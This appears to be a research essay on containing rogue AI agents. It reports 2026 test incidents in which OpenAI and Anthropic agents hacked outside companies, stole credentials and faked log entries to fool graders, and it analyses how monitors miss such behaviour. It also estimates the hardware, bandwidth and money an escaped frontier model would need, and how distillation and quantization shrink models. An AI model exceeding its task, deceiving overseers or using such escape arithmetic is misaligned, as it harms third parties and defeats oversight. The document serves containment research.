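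On July 19, agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems set off the alarm that led to the discovery. This was eleven days after agents got back onto the internet and eight days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same attack, confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

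Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the active tests within about a day. Finding every running version of the model took longer, even though OpenAI was searching its own servers. Its staff reported the whole model family shut down by July 23, but on July 29 they came across another version that was still running. The shutdown didn't interrupt service for any customers. If the authorities had cut off a data center instead, interruptions would have been hard to avoid.

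Stopping the agents did not delete anything they had written. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found stolen keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 message-board repositories. An emergency team that shuts down one model therefore also has to remove what it left behind, or the next model may use it.

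The attack on OpenAI's own systems is arguably more worrying for containment than the one on Hugging Face. While trying to pass a test, the agents became administrators of a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines, and obtained access tokens for a service that stored company secrets. OpenAI doesn't report that they reached any weights, but an agent trying to copy its own weights would need this kind of access.

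### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, it announced three incidents. It found a fourth in August. In each test, Claude, Anthropic's model, had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a practice machine. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models therefore didn't break out of anything, although they did break in:

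- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with a similar name. It did this in four separate runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
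- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after failing to find a way to abort its task.

Anthropic's summary doesn't specify which servers ran the models, but Claude's weights are not public and nothing in the summary suggests that they moved. Only the Mythos 5 incident put code the model wrote on many outside machines, and that code was an ordinary program that didn't contain the model. Axios reports in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* that the package was online for about an hour, but doesn't say who took it down.

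The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three for about three months. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations about the first three incidents, and neither had noticed. Anthropic has since searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The research model stopped its attack when it worked out that its target was real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on. Anthropic doesn't explain in its summary what ended the other runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Nobody at Anthropic knew of a break-in, so the company can't have ended the runs in response to one, and presumably the tests just finished.

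### Faster ways to stop an agent

Both companies have since tried to shorten the delay, mostly by having AI models monitor other models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders to the most severe alerts then have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without human involvement. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that it was also developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, and to end a test automatically if alerted staff didn't respond.

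If all of this works, an agent could continue for about an hour after a monitor first flags it. The agents at Hugging Face needed most of 13 hours to spread from one server to several clusters, so this would be a big improvement. But even an instant halt would have made almost no difference in July, because nobody gave the order for eleven days.

A lot therefore depends on the monitors. OpenAI calculates that its current ones would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, and the next one may look different. A similar exercise at Anthropic had mixed results. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behavior. Another type, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly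 wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Axios also describes an earlier Anthropic test with 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. The monitor missed the same 20 attacks in every trial, and only eight were caught in every trial.

An agent might also tamper with the records that a monitor reads. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. But OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Both groups agree that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and Wijk and colleagues add that the fakes they saw were small, obvious tests. The transcripts also showed the agents preparing these fakes. An agent trying to deceive its operators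 would presumably have been more careful.

Monitoring also costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the figure in its title and quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admitting that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. A company short of chips will be tempted to monitor less, and it will also be tempted to let a suspicious job finish, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

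### Looking for rogue AI from outside

Developers can fail to notice their own agents' escapes for weeks, so perhaps outsiders should watch for them too. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether outsiders could use public information and the methods of cybersecurity analysts to detect an AI operating beyond human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 unnamed experts from fields including AI security, cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. From this work, they listed 12 observable traces and rated how feasible and useful it would be to monitor each one.

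Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees had the most confidence in network traffic to the companies that run AI models as a trace of rogue agents. The researchers argue that frontier models increasingly depend on long computation at the time of use, which a small number of cloud providers worldwide handle. An agent that relies on such a model must keep contacting one of these providers, which makes them a chokepoint. The researchers consider this chokepoint the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent at present, though they rate the feasibility of monitoring it as only medium. They also think stolen weights are becoming less of a concern than what agents do with access to hosted models.

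This supports premises 1 and 2 of the containment argument, at least for frontier models. But watching the chokepoint from outside probably wouldn't have revealed the attack on Hugging Face. The agents and their model were both inside OpenAI, so the requests between them never had to cross the public internet. The compromised servers at Hugging Face only fetched commands from a public page and didn't contact an AI provider. Outside monitoring would work better for an agent that had moved its scaffold to someone else's machine and kept calling a hosted model from there.

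The interviewees also discussed the constraints on running models on "edge" hardware (users' own devices). If those constraints keep capable agents off such devices, the chokepoint will last. Bollinger and colleagues are less sure, warning that outsiders can see less as AI moves from the cloud to local machines and that the opportunity for detection may be closing. An agent whose model runs entirely on its own hardware has no provider to contact, and some models already fit on a single graphics card.

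Hugging Face ran a capable model outside the big providers when it responded to the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they looked like an attack. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own servers. Nobody outside the company could have stopped that model by cutting off its access.

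*Signals in the Noise* came out in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack became public, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they had no confirmed incident to check their methods against. Their fourteen interviews can show what informed people expect, but not how often a monitor would miss something or raise a false alarm.

### Were the agents rogue?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI agents could take over the internet. According to the Associated Press's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), researchers and experts increasingly find it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their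 agents will stay in test environments.

Sceptics reply that the agents were only following instructions. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Techdirt, 2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures other important issues. The facts partly support the sceptics. The agents at both companies were trying to complete tests that people had given them, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task.

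But OpenAI's agents weren't "only following instructions". They were told to use one specified flaw, and many of them noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, or wrong, and did it anyway. A few refused. The description fits Anthropic's models better, because their prompts never stated which systems were off limits. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the targets were real. The hints made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

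To stop an agent, knowing where its weights are matters more than knowing its motive. If agents took over a large part of the internet while still calling a hosted model, the model's provider could end the attack by refusing to serve them, although many compromised machines would still need to be cleaned up. The provider would first have to notice the attack or hear about it from a victim who had managed to identify the provider. Refusing service would achieve nothing if the weights had been copied off the provider's servers or if the model were open-weight. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon.

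In the 2026 incidents, the model's weights apparently stayed on the developer's servers, but this is weak evidence that they would stay there if an agent tried to take them. An agent that is trying to pass a test has little reason to copy itself elsewhere, since the copy wouldn't improve its score.

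## Running a frontier-scale model outside its home data center

A leading model copied off its developer's servers would need other hardware to run on. Two ordinary AI servers can hold a trillion-parameter model, but the largest hosted models may be several times bigger. Perhaps only a purpose-built cluster with very fast links between its chips could run those at a useful speed, in which case premise 1 would still be true for them, even of inference.

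### The 2024 exchange

In the forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that people who work on AI safety were neglecting the danger of an AI that copies itself from machine to machine, covers its own costs and adapts to attempts to stop it. The post led to a long argument about whether such an AI could find enough hardware, including a short calculation in the comments.

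One commenter guessed that a leading model's weights might take up 5 TB at 4-bit precision, which would fit on 8 to 12 servers with eight H100s each. The commenter thought an ordinary data-center internet connection of 1 GB per second might be enough to link the servers, and asked whether anyone had worked it out.

Hjalmar Wijk gave numbers in the thread, but warned that he had hastily reconstructed them from old spreadsheets and might have made a mistake. Wijk is chief scientist at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and he later co-wrote the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He also wrote the thread's most careful comment on whether people could shut down rogue AIs. *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, the forum's listing, shows that Ryan Greenblatt, another of the Hugging Face investigators, replied to that comment.

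### A 10 TB model on twenty servers

Wijk assumed a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 10 TB at 8 bits each. Many layers of such a model contain alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only part of the model, a quarter in Wijk's example, which greatly reduces the computation needed. But the next token may need different experts, so all 10 TB should stay in fast memory.

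Twenty servers with eight H100s each have 12.8 TB of fast memory in total, enough to hold the weights and leave some working memory. With pipeline parallelism, each server holds consecutive layers, and only the intermediate results travel between servers. Each result is a list of numbers whose length depends on the model's width, which Wijk set at 32,768.

The rest is arithmetic:

1. At one byte per number, each token sends about 32 kB from one server to the next.
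2. A link of 1 GB per second can carry at most about 30,000 of these results per second. Wijk wasn't sure how much of that a real link would achieve, so he halved it to 15,000.
3. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. With 2.5 trillion active parameters, that is 5 trillion operations per token, or 250 billion for each server.
4. At 15,000 tokens per second, each server performs 3.75 × 10^15 operations per second. Its eight H100s could perform about 16 × 10^15, so it runs at roughly 23% of capacity.

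Wijk gave the result as 20–25%. He called the link speed "sort of borderline, probably works but not obviously".

A low percentage means that much of the hardware is wasted, but it doesn't make the model slow. An operator whose chips are idle three quarters of the time needs about four times as many for the same output as one whose chips are always busy. Real data centers don't keep their chips fully busy either, so the actual penalty is smaller. It would matter a great deal to a company that sells access to its model, but it matters less for a rogue AI that only has to keep running, since 15,000 tokens per second is still a lot of text.

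### What would break the estimate

Wijk said the link could be much more limiting with a sparser model (one that uses a smaller share of its weights for each token), chips with a different balance of computing speed and memory, or a less reliable connection.

Models have since become much sparser. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, or one in 31. If Wijk's model were that sparse, its servers would run at about 3% of capacity, because each token would need an eighth as much computing but the servers would still have to send 32 kB per token over the link. However, Kimi K2 is also narrower, at 7,168 numbers per token, and fits on two servers. Repeating Wijk's calculation with these figures gives about 14% of capacity, which is worse than his estimate but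 not prohibitive.

Nobody outside the leading companies can check the 10 TB figure, because the developers of the largest hosted models don't say how big those models are. It is about ten times the size that Barnett gives for the top open-weight models of 2026, so Wijk's example is pessimistic for those, but it might be about right for the largest hosted models. Newer chips make the task easier. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2.3 TB of fast memory, so five such servers could hold the 10 TB model.

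Wijk's calculation leaves out working memory, which could be a tighter limit than the link. After loading the weights, the twenty servers have 2.8 TB of memory left. If a text of 100,000 tokens takes 25 GB, as in the earlier example, they can hold about 110 such texts at once. A model this large might need more memory per text, although many recent designs need far less.

With that many agents active, most of the experts are in use, so each server has to read nearly all of its 500 GB of weights every time it processes a batch of tokens. This takes about 19 milliseconds. Each token has to pass through all twenty servers, which takes at least 0.37 seconds. Together, the 110 agents would write about 300 tokens per second, or 2% of what Wijk's link could carry. The link matters more when agents are reading, because a server can process thousands of tokens of existing text at once.

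### Total output and the wait for each token

An agent can't start its next token until the current one has passed through every server. Running more agents in parallel raises total output but doesn't shorten this wait.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, express the time a result takes to travel from one machine to the next as:

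time per hop = signal delay + (texts processed together × bytes per text) ÷ link speed

A faster link shortens only the second part, because the signal delay depends mostly on distance and the route the data takes. The table applies the formula to Wijk's model with a single agent. Each server then reads only a quarter of its weights, which takes about 5 milliseconds. The table assumes a signal delay of 20 milliseconds between cities and almost none within a building. All the figures are upper limits.

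| Location of the servers | Link speed | Total tokens per second the link can carry | Tokens per second for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building | 1 GB/s | 30,000 | 10 |
| Twenty cities | 1 GB/s | 30,000 | 2 |
| Twenty cities | 100 Mbit/s, a typical home connection | 380 | 1.8 |

Spreading the servers over twenty cities makes the agent five times slower, even with the same bandwidth. Switching to home connections then cuts the maximum total throughput by a factor of 80 but barely slows a single agent. At 2 tokens per second, a job that takes an hour on a hosted model running at 60 tokens per second would take 30 hours.

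Chen and colleagues split a language model with 30 billion parameters evenly among three Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards in separate machines and had it work on 32 short texts at once. They tested it in a data center, with links of 45 gigabits per second, and over the internet between Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with links of 331 and 76.5 megabits per second, which are more than 100 times slower. Sending data between machines took 10 milliseconds in the data center, or 18% of the total time, and 58 milliseconds over the internet, or 57%. These figures imply that the model took about 1.8 times as long to produce each token over the internet.

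That penalty is mild for such slow links because the machines had to send only about 13 kB for each text. Chen and colleagues then built BloomBee to reduce it. BloomBee puts more layers on fewer machines, skips machines with poor connections, compresses the data, and keeps each card busy with one group of texts while another group's results are in transit. Compared with earlier systems of this kind, it increased total output by up to 1.76 times and cut the average delay by up to 43%.

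BloomBee is designed to maximize total output rather than speed, for jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as processing a large collection of documents. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation of a single text, initially made it slower. In this method, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses together. Over slow links, sending the wrong guesses took more time than the right ones saved, until the researchers added a filter that drops unlikely guesses before transmission.

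Splitting a large model across distant servers can still be much faster than running it on a single small GPU that fetches most of the weights from ordinary memory as needed. According to *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025), earlier researchers had shown this with servers that each had only a few gigabytes of GPU memory.

But the model in the three-state test was more than 300 times smaller than Wijk's. As a model gets larger, the number of machines it needs grows much faster than the amount of data per token, which rises only from 13 kB to 32 kB in these two examples. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so a 10 TB model would need more than 300 of them. With a delay of 20 milliseconds at each hop, a token would take over six seconds to get through the chain, and an agent would write about seven words a minute. The machines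 would also all have to be online at the same time. If each was available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 313 would be available only 4% of the time. Spare machines would help, but they would make the system larger and more complicated.

A model of that size could therefore run on a modest number of AI servers, but not usefully on gaming computers scattered through people's homes. Premise 1 is right only if it means that the largest models need specialised hardware, not that inference needs a giant facility. Models that fit on one card avoid this limitation, but they are less capable.

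If Wijk's twenty servers were at different addresses, each would fall below the draft treaty's reporting threshold, and inspectors would have to discover the forbidden link between them. But the servers depend on one another, so responders who found and unplugged one would stop the whole model, at least until a replacement had loaded the missing 500 GB. Twenty complete copies at separate sites would be much harder to stop, but would need twenty times the hardware.

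### One ten-millionth of the world's chips

In an online discussion of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, one commenter estimated that running one copy of the company's model Agent-2 would take about a ten-millionth of the world's computing power. OpenBrain owned about 15% of that power and could run something like a million copies at once by using its whole share, so each copy would need about one part in seven million, which the commenter rounded. The commenter was disagreeing with a reader who thought Agent-2 sounded so expensive to run that only a few servers could hold a stolen copy, and that their administrators would surely notice it.

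The commenter agreed that Agent-2 couldn't run on a personal computer, but guessed that many servers were large enough, including some in universities and hobby projects. That share of the world's AI chips would be about four to six H100s today.

The *AI 2027* estimate is far below Wijk's 160 H100s, mainly because it averages the hardware over many agents. Agents in a data center can share one set of weights, but running even one agent requires enough memory for the entire model. If Wijk's servers support 110 agents, for example, each agent needs about 1.5 H100s on average, yet two H100s could not run even one. Where an escaped model could run depends on the hardware needed for the first agent, and the *AI 2027* estimate is too low for that unless Agent-2's weights would fit in 320 to 480 GB.

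Even so, a very successful register might miss 1% of AI chips. Those chips would be enough for about 2,300 groups of 160, although nobody knows how many of them are in suitable groups.

### How large a scattered population could grow

Segerie's post describes a simple way an AI could multiply. If a GPU costs $1 an hour and the AI can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for another copy, which also earns money. The number of copies then grows exponentially until something limits it. Segerie expects the number to level off eventually, but says the AI might by then be like an endemic virus.

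A sceptic in the comments thought this threat overrated, at least for AIs that are not far beyond human ability. Such AIs would have to operate at the fringes of society while people constantly tried to find them, and the more work they did, the easier they would be to detect. The sceptic accepted that it might be hard to stop them from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. AIs spending millions of dollars would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and the authorities have many ways of finding those.

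The size of the model makes this argument stronger. At $1 per GPU-hour, Wijk's 160 H100s would cost about $1.4 million a year. That is only about $1.50 an hour for each of 110 agents, which a capable agent could perhaps earn. But an escaped model of this size would need more than a million dollars' worth of computing a year from the beginning, so it couldn't start with one agent doing odd jobs and grow from there.

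Another commenter doubted that the authorities could close off legitimate computing power so easily, because they would have to police everybody who buys or rents an eight-GPU server. Wijk was also sceptical, pointing out that a great many GPUs around the world are untracked and that strict controls in the United States and allied countries could fail if a few other countries had looser ones. He thought a single installation would be very hard to find because it wouldn't use much power. He compared scattered groups of rogue AIs to insurgents and hacker networks, which governments have rarely eliminated completely, even at great expense.

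Wijk, however, claimed only that rogue AIs of roughly human ability "might be difficult to fully shut down", even if the world made a concerted effort. He did not expect them to match the computing power of a well-funded company, or to control 5% of the world's GPUs. He thought the world could keep them from getting most of the supply, and that their position would worsen over time as people handled new chips more carefully. He also did not claim that survival alone would let them take over or do significant damage.

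The sceptic's argument is mostly about large operations, while Wijk's is about whether the last small ones would survive, so both could be right. In that case, cutting off computing power would keep the rogue AI population small without eliminating it.

A small population of agents might still do harm. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If Wijk's model could support 110 agents on 160 H100s, 700 agents would need seven times as many, or 1,120 H100s, which is about 0.003% of the world's AI computing power. Each agent would generate fewer than three tokens per second, and OpenAI's agents presumably ran much faster. But they could still complete an attack that took days in July if nobody interrupted them for several weeks.

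METR later reached a less cautious conclusion than Wijk's comment. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, METR concluded that there were no decisive barriers to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale, possibly to the equivalent of millions of people. At 1.5 H100s each, a million agents would need about 4% of the world's AI computing power, close to the share that Wijk didn't expect rogue AIs to reach. They would need less if they ran smaller models, or if each agent did the work of several people, as agents that never sleep might. Even so, it is hard to see how rogue agents could number in the millions if they were shut out of most of the chip supply.

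People also might not try very hard to shut the AIs down. One participant in the 2024 thread put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60%. The participant knew of no law against an AI operating by itself, and removing them all would require the cooperation of dozens of countries or cyberattacks on those that refused. If the AIs behaved like small, mostly harmless businesses, governments might not think the effort worthwhile.

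The sceptic also didn't worry much about survivors because they would fall behind while hiding, as the leading companies kept training better models with vastly more hardware. The sceptic compared them to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something far worse. But if governments stopped AI development because it had become too dangerous, survivors could start to catch up. The sceptic replied that a world able to enforce such a pause could also easily restrict rogue AIs. Another commenter thought it might be considerably harder to cut off rogue AIs completely than to slow down companies, which have employees and addresses, and guessed that powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

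Wijk suggested that if tests showed an AI was too unskilled to avoid being shut down, this would be fairly strong evidence that it posed no threat. Greenblatt agreed about escaped AIs but replied that an AI could also cause serious problems with the access its own developer gave it, and Wijk accepted this correction.

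## Distillation and quantization: how much ability fits on one graphics card

The largest open-weight models need whole AI servers. Far more people own a gaming card, but even the fastest, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has only 32 GB of memory. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). To fit on that card, each parameter would have to take up less than a tenth of a bit.

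Developers have two main ways to make models smaller. Quantization keeps all the parameters but stores each one less precisely. Anyone with the weights can do this with little compute, but it shrinks a model only about fourfold before quality suffers. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The new model can be many times smaller than the original, but it is a different model and usually has a narrower range of abilities.

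### Rounding the weights

With 4 bits per weight, a computer can distinguish only 16 values. Quantization therefore divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. In a simple 4-bit version, the steps are:

1. Find the largest weight in the block, ignoring minus signs.
2. Divide it by 7 to get the scale, since the stored numbers will run from −7 to 7.
3. Divide every weight in the block by the scale and round to the nearest whole number.
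4. Store the whole numbers, plus one scale for the block.

When the model runs, the chip multiplies each whole number by the scale to get back an approximate weight. The table shows this for a block of six weights. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.10 at 4 bits. At 2 bits, the only levels are −1, 0 and 1, so the scale is 0.70.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.07 | −0.70 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
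| Stored at 4 bits | 4 | −1 | 1 | −7 | 2 | 6 |
| Restored from 4 bits | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Stored at 2 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Restored from 2 bits | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

The largest error is 0.04 at 4 bits and 0.28 at 2 bits, where half of the weights are rounded to zero. At 8 bits, with levels from −127 to 127, no error could exceed 0.003.

Small blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights. If one weight in this block were 7.0, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0, and most of the others would round to zero. But each block's scale takes up memory. If 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, each weight takes up 4.25 bits, and a 27-billion-parameter model needs 14.3 GB instead of 13.5.

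Better methods run sample text through the model and adjust the rounding so that the errors partly cancel out. Some developers also train the model to tolerate rounding. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20B and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, both with most of their weights already at about 4 bits, so the models' published scores include any loss from the rounding.

### What the rounding costs

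Quantizing a model to 8 bits reduces its ability very little. Kurtic, Marques, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format caused no real loss of accuracy at any model size, while 8-bit integers lost 1–3%. Storing the weights in 4 bits worked about as well as using 8-bit integers.

The losses grow quickly below 4 bits. Liu, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Four-bit weights caused almost no loss, but fewer bits carried a serious risk of lower accuracy, which depended on the model and the difficulty of the task.

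A fixed amount of memory can hold either a large model with less precise weights or a smaller one with more precise weights. A card with 27 GB free could hold 27 billion parameters at 8 bits each or 54 billion at 4 bits. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran more than 35,000 experiments on this tradeoff, and 4 bits was almost always the best choice. At 3 bits, the extra parameters no longer made up for the lost precision.

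Most of these tests used fairly short texts, but an agent may work through very long ones. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru, Song and colleagues, 2025) included texts of more than 64,000 tokens. Eight-bit versions scored about 0.8% lower on average, while 4-bit versions scored up to 59% lower on some of the long texts. The size of the drop was hard to predict. One 4-bit method barely affected a large Qwen model but lowered the score of a similarly sized Llama model by 32% on the same task.

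Dong, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested compressed models as agents in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* Four-bit versions did 1–3% worse at planning a sequence of steps and using tools, but 10–15% worse in realistic applications.

Small errors may add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 37%. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because agents can often notice a mistake and try again. Errors also matter less if a rogue AI has many copies and only one of them has to succeed. But a 4-bit model that does almost as well as the original on short questions could still be noticeably worse at working alone for hours. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be more robust.

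### Training a small model on a large one's output

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In ordinary training, the model learns to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. In the classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a small "student" model learns to match all of a large "teacher" model's probabilities. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise:

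loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The sum covers every possible next token, and training averages the loss over all positions in the text.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The loss is 0.60, and its minimum, if the student matched the teacher exactly, is about 0.38. The student learns that Canberra is the answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, so it gets more information from each token than it would from the correct answer alone. Hinton and colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities during training so that the unlikely tokens counted for more.

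A simpler form of distillation uses only the teacher's written answers. The teacher answers a large number of questions, and the student trains on the answers as ordinary text. This works even with a hosted model whose weights and probabilities are secret, so some of a model's ability can leave a data center through its normal answers even if its weights never do. Providers usually forbid customers to do this, but they can't always tell who is doing it.

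The Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its 671-billion-parameter R1 model by training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. Epoch AI has scores for one of these distilled models, built on Qwen2.5 32B, and for an ordinary version of Qwen2.5 32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the ordinary version got 47%, the distilled model 62% and R1 about 71%. The distilled model therefore closed roughly 60% of the gap with a twentieth of R1's parameters. Four months later, DeepSeek distilled a newer R1 into a model with 8 billion parameters, which got 61%.

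This kind of distillation takes little computing because the student has already had most of its training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the 32-billion-parameter student went through them twice, the training would take about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. The draft treaty would require approval only at 10^22, and 16 H100s running at half speed could finish the job in a little over two days at 16-bit precision. A limit on large training runs might therefore do little to stop people from distilling existing models.

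### Why the copy is usually narrower

A student learns mostly what its examples cover. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The students picked up ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters but improved little on tasks that few examples covered. R1's students did better, perhaps because their examples contained whole chains of reasoning for them to learn from.

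A small model can also store fewer facts. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares two recent open-weight models that fit on a gaming card at 4 bits. On a test of factual knowledge, Qwen3.8 27B answered 17% of the questions correctly and Nanbeige4.3-33B answered 12%. This may be less of a handicap than it seems, because an agent with internet access can look up many facts, though it still has to know what to look for.

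The student also trains only on situations its teacher got into. A good teacher makes few mistakes, so its answers contain few examples of recovering from one. When the student makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation it wasn't trained on, and this is more likely on a long task. Some newer methods reduce the problem by having the student write the answers and the teacher correct them.

A narrow model could still be dangerous, since a rogue AI doesn't need to write poetry or know much history. A model distilled mainly for programming and computer administration might keep the abilities that a rogue agent would need.

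### How fast a model runs on one card

A model that generates one token at a time for one user has a simple speed limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second. CodeSOTA's *RTX 5090. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026) lists 1,792 GB per second for the RTX 5090, 1.78 times the figure for the older RTX 4090, which therefore reads about 1,000 GB per second. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 13.5 GB, so the older card could generate about 75 tokens per second (1,000 ÷ 13.5) and the newer card about 130. Real speeds are somewhat lower because no card sustains its peak bandwidth.

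Seventy-five tokens per second is more than 3,000 words a minute, so a model that fits on one card is fast enough to matter. Premise 4 therefore holds only if such a model is too weak to matter.

The formula also explains why quantization makes models faster as well as smaller. At 16 bits, the same model would take 54 GB, and a card with enough memory to hold it would still run it at only a quarter of the speed.

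Mixture-of-experts models are faster still, because they read only some of their weights for each token. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, has 15 billion parameters but uses only 2.77 billion per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026). At 4 bits, that is about 1.4 GB per token, so the limit on the older card is over 700 tokens per second. Even a desktop computer without a graphics card, reading its main memory at around 90 GB per second, could produce about 60 tokens per second. But the model is much less capable than Qwen3.8 27B, scoring 11 to Qwen's 20 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests.

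Long texts slow a model down, because for each new token the chip must also read the numbers it has stored for the text so far. In the earlier example, these took up about 25 GB per 100,000 tokens. An RTX 5090 that holds the 13.5 GB model has room for about 74,000 tokens. When its memory is full, the card must read 32 GB for each new token, so its limit falls from 130 to 56 tokens per second. Many recent models store much less and slow down less.

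Models also differ in how many tokens they use per task. Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B both score 20 on the Intelligence Index, but Qwen uses 110,000 tokens per task and Nanbeige uses 158,000. Nanbeige also has more weights to read, so on the older card the formula gives at least 43 minutes per task for Nanbeige and at least 24 minutes for Qwen.

A card can exceed this limit by working on several texts at once, because each reading of the weights then produces one token per text. The RTX 5090 can perform about 210 trillion operations per second, and the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion per token. The card could produce up to 3,900 tokens per second in total if it worked on about 30 texts at once. But the texts would have to share the remaining memory, which would leave room for only about 2,500 tokens each. One card could therefore run only a few agents with useful amounts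 of text.

### How long frontier ability takes to reach one card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one RTX 5090 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% seven months later.

The real lag was probably a bit longer. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Developers also normally publish scores for the full-precision version of a model, but EXAONE 4.0 takes up 64 GB at 16 bits and fits on the card only if it is quantized, which can reduce its performance.

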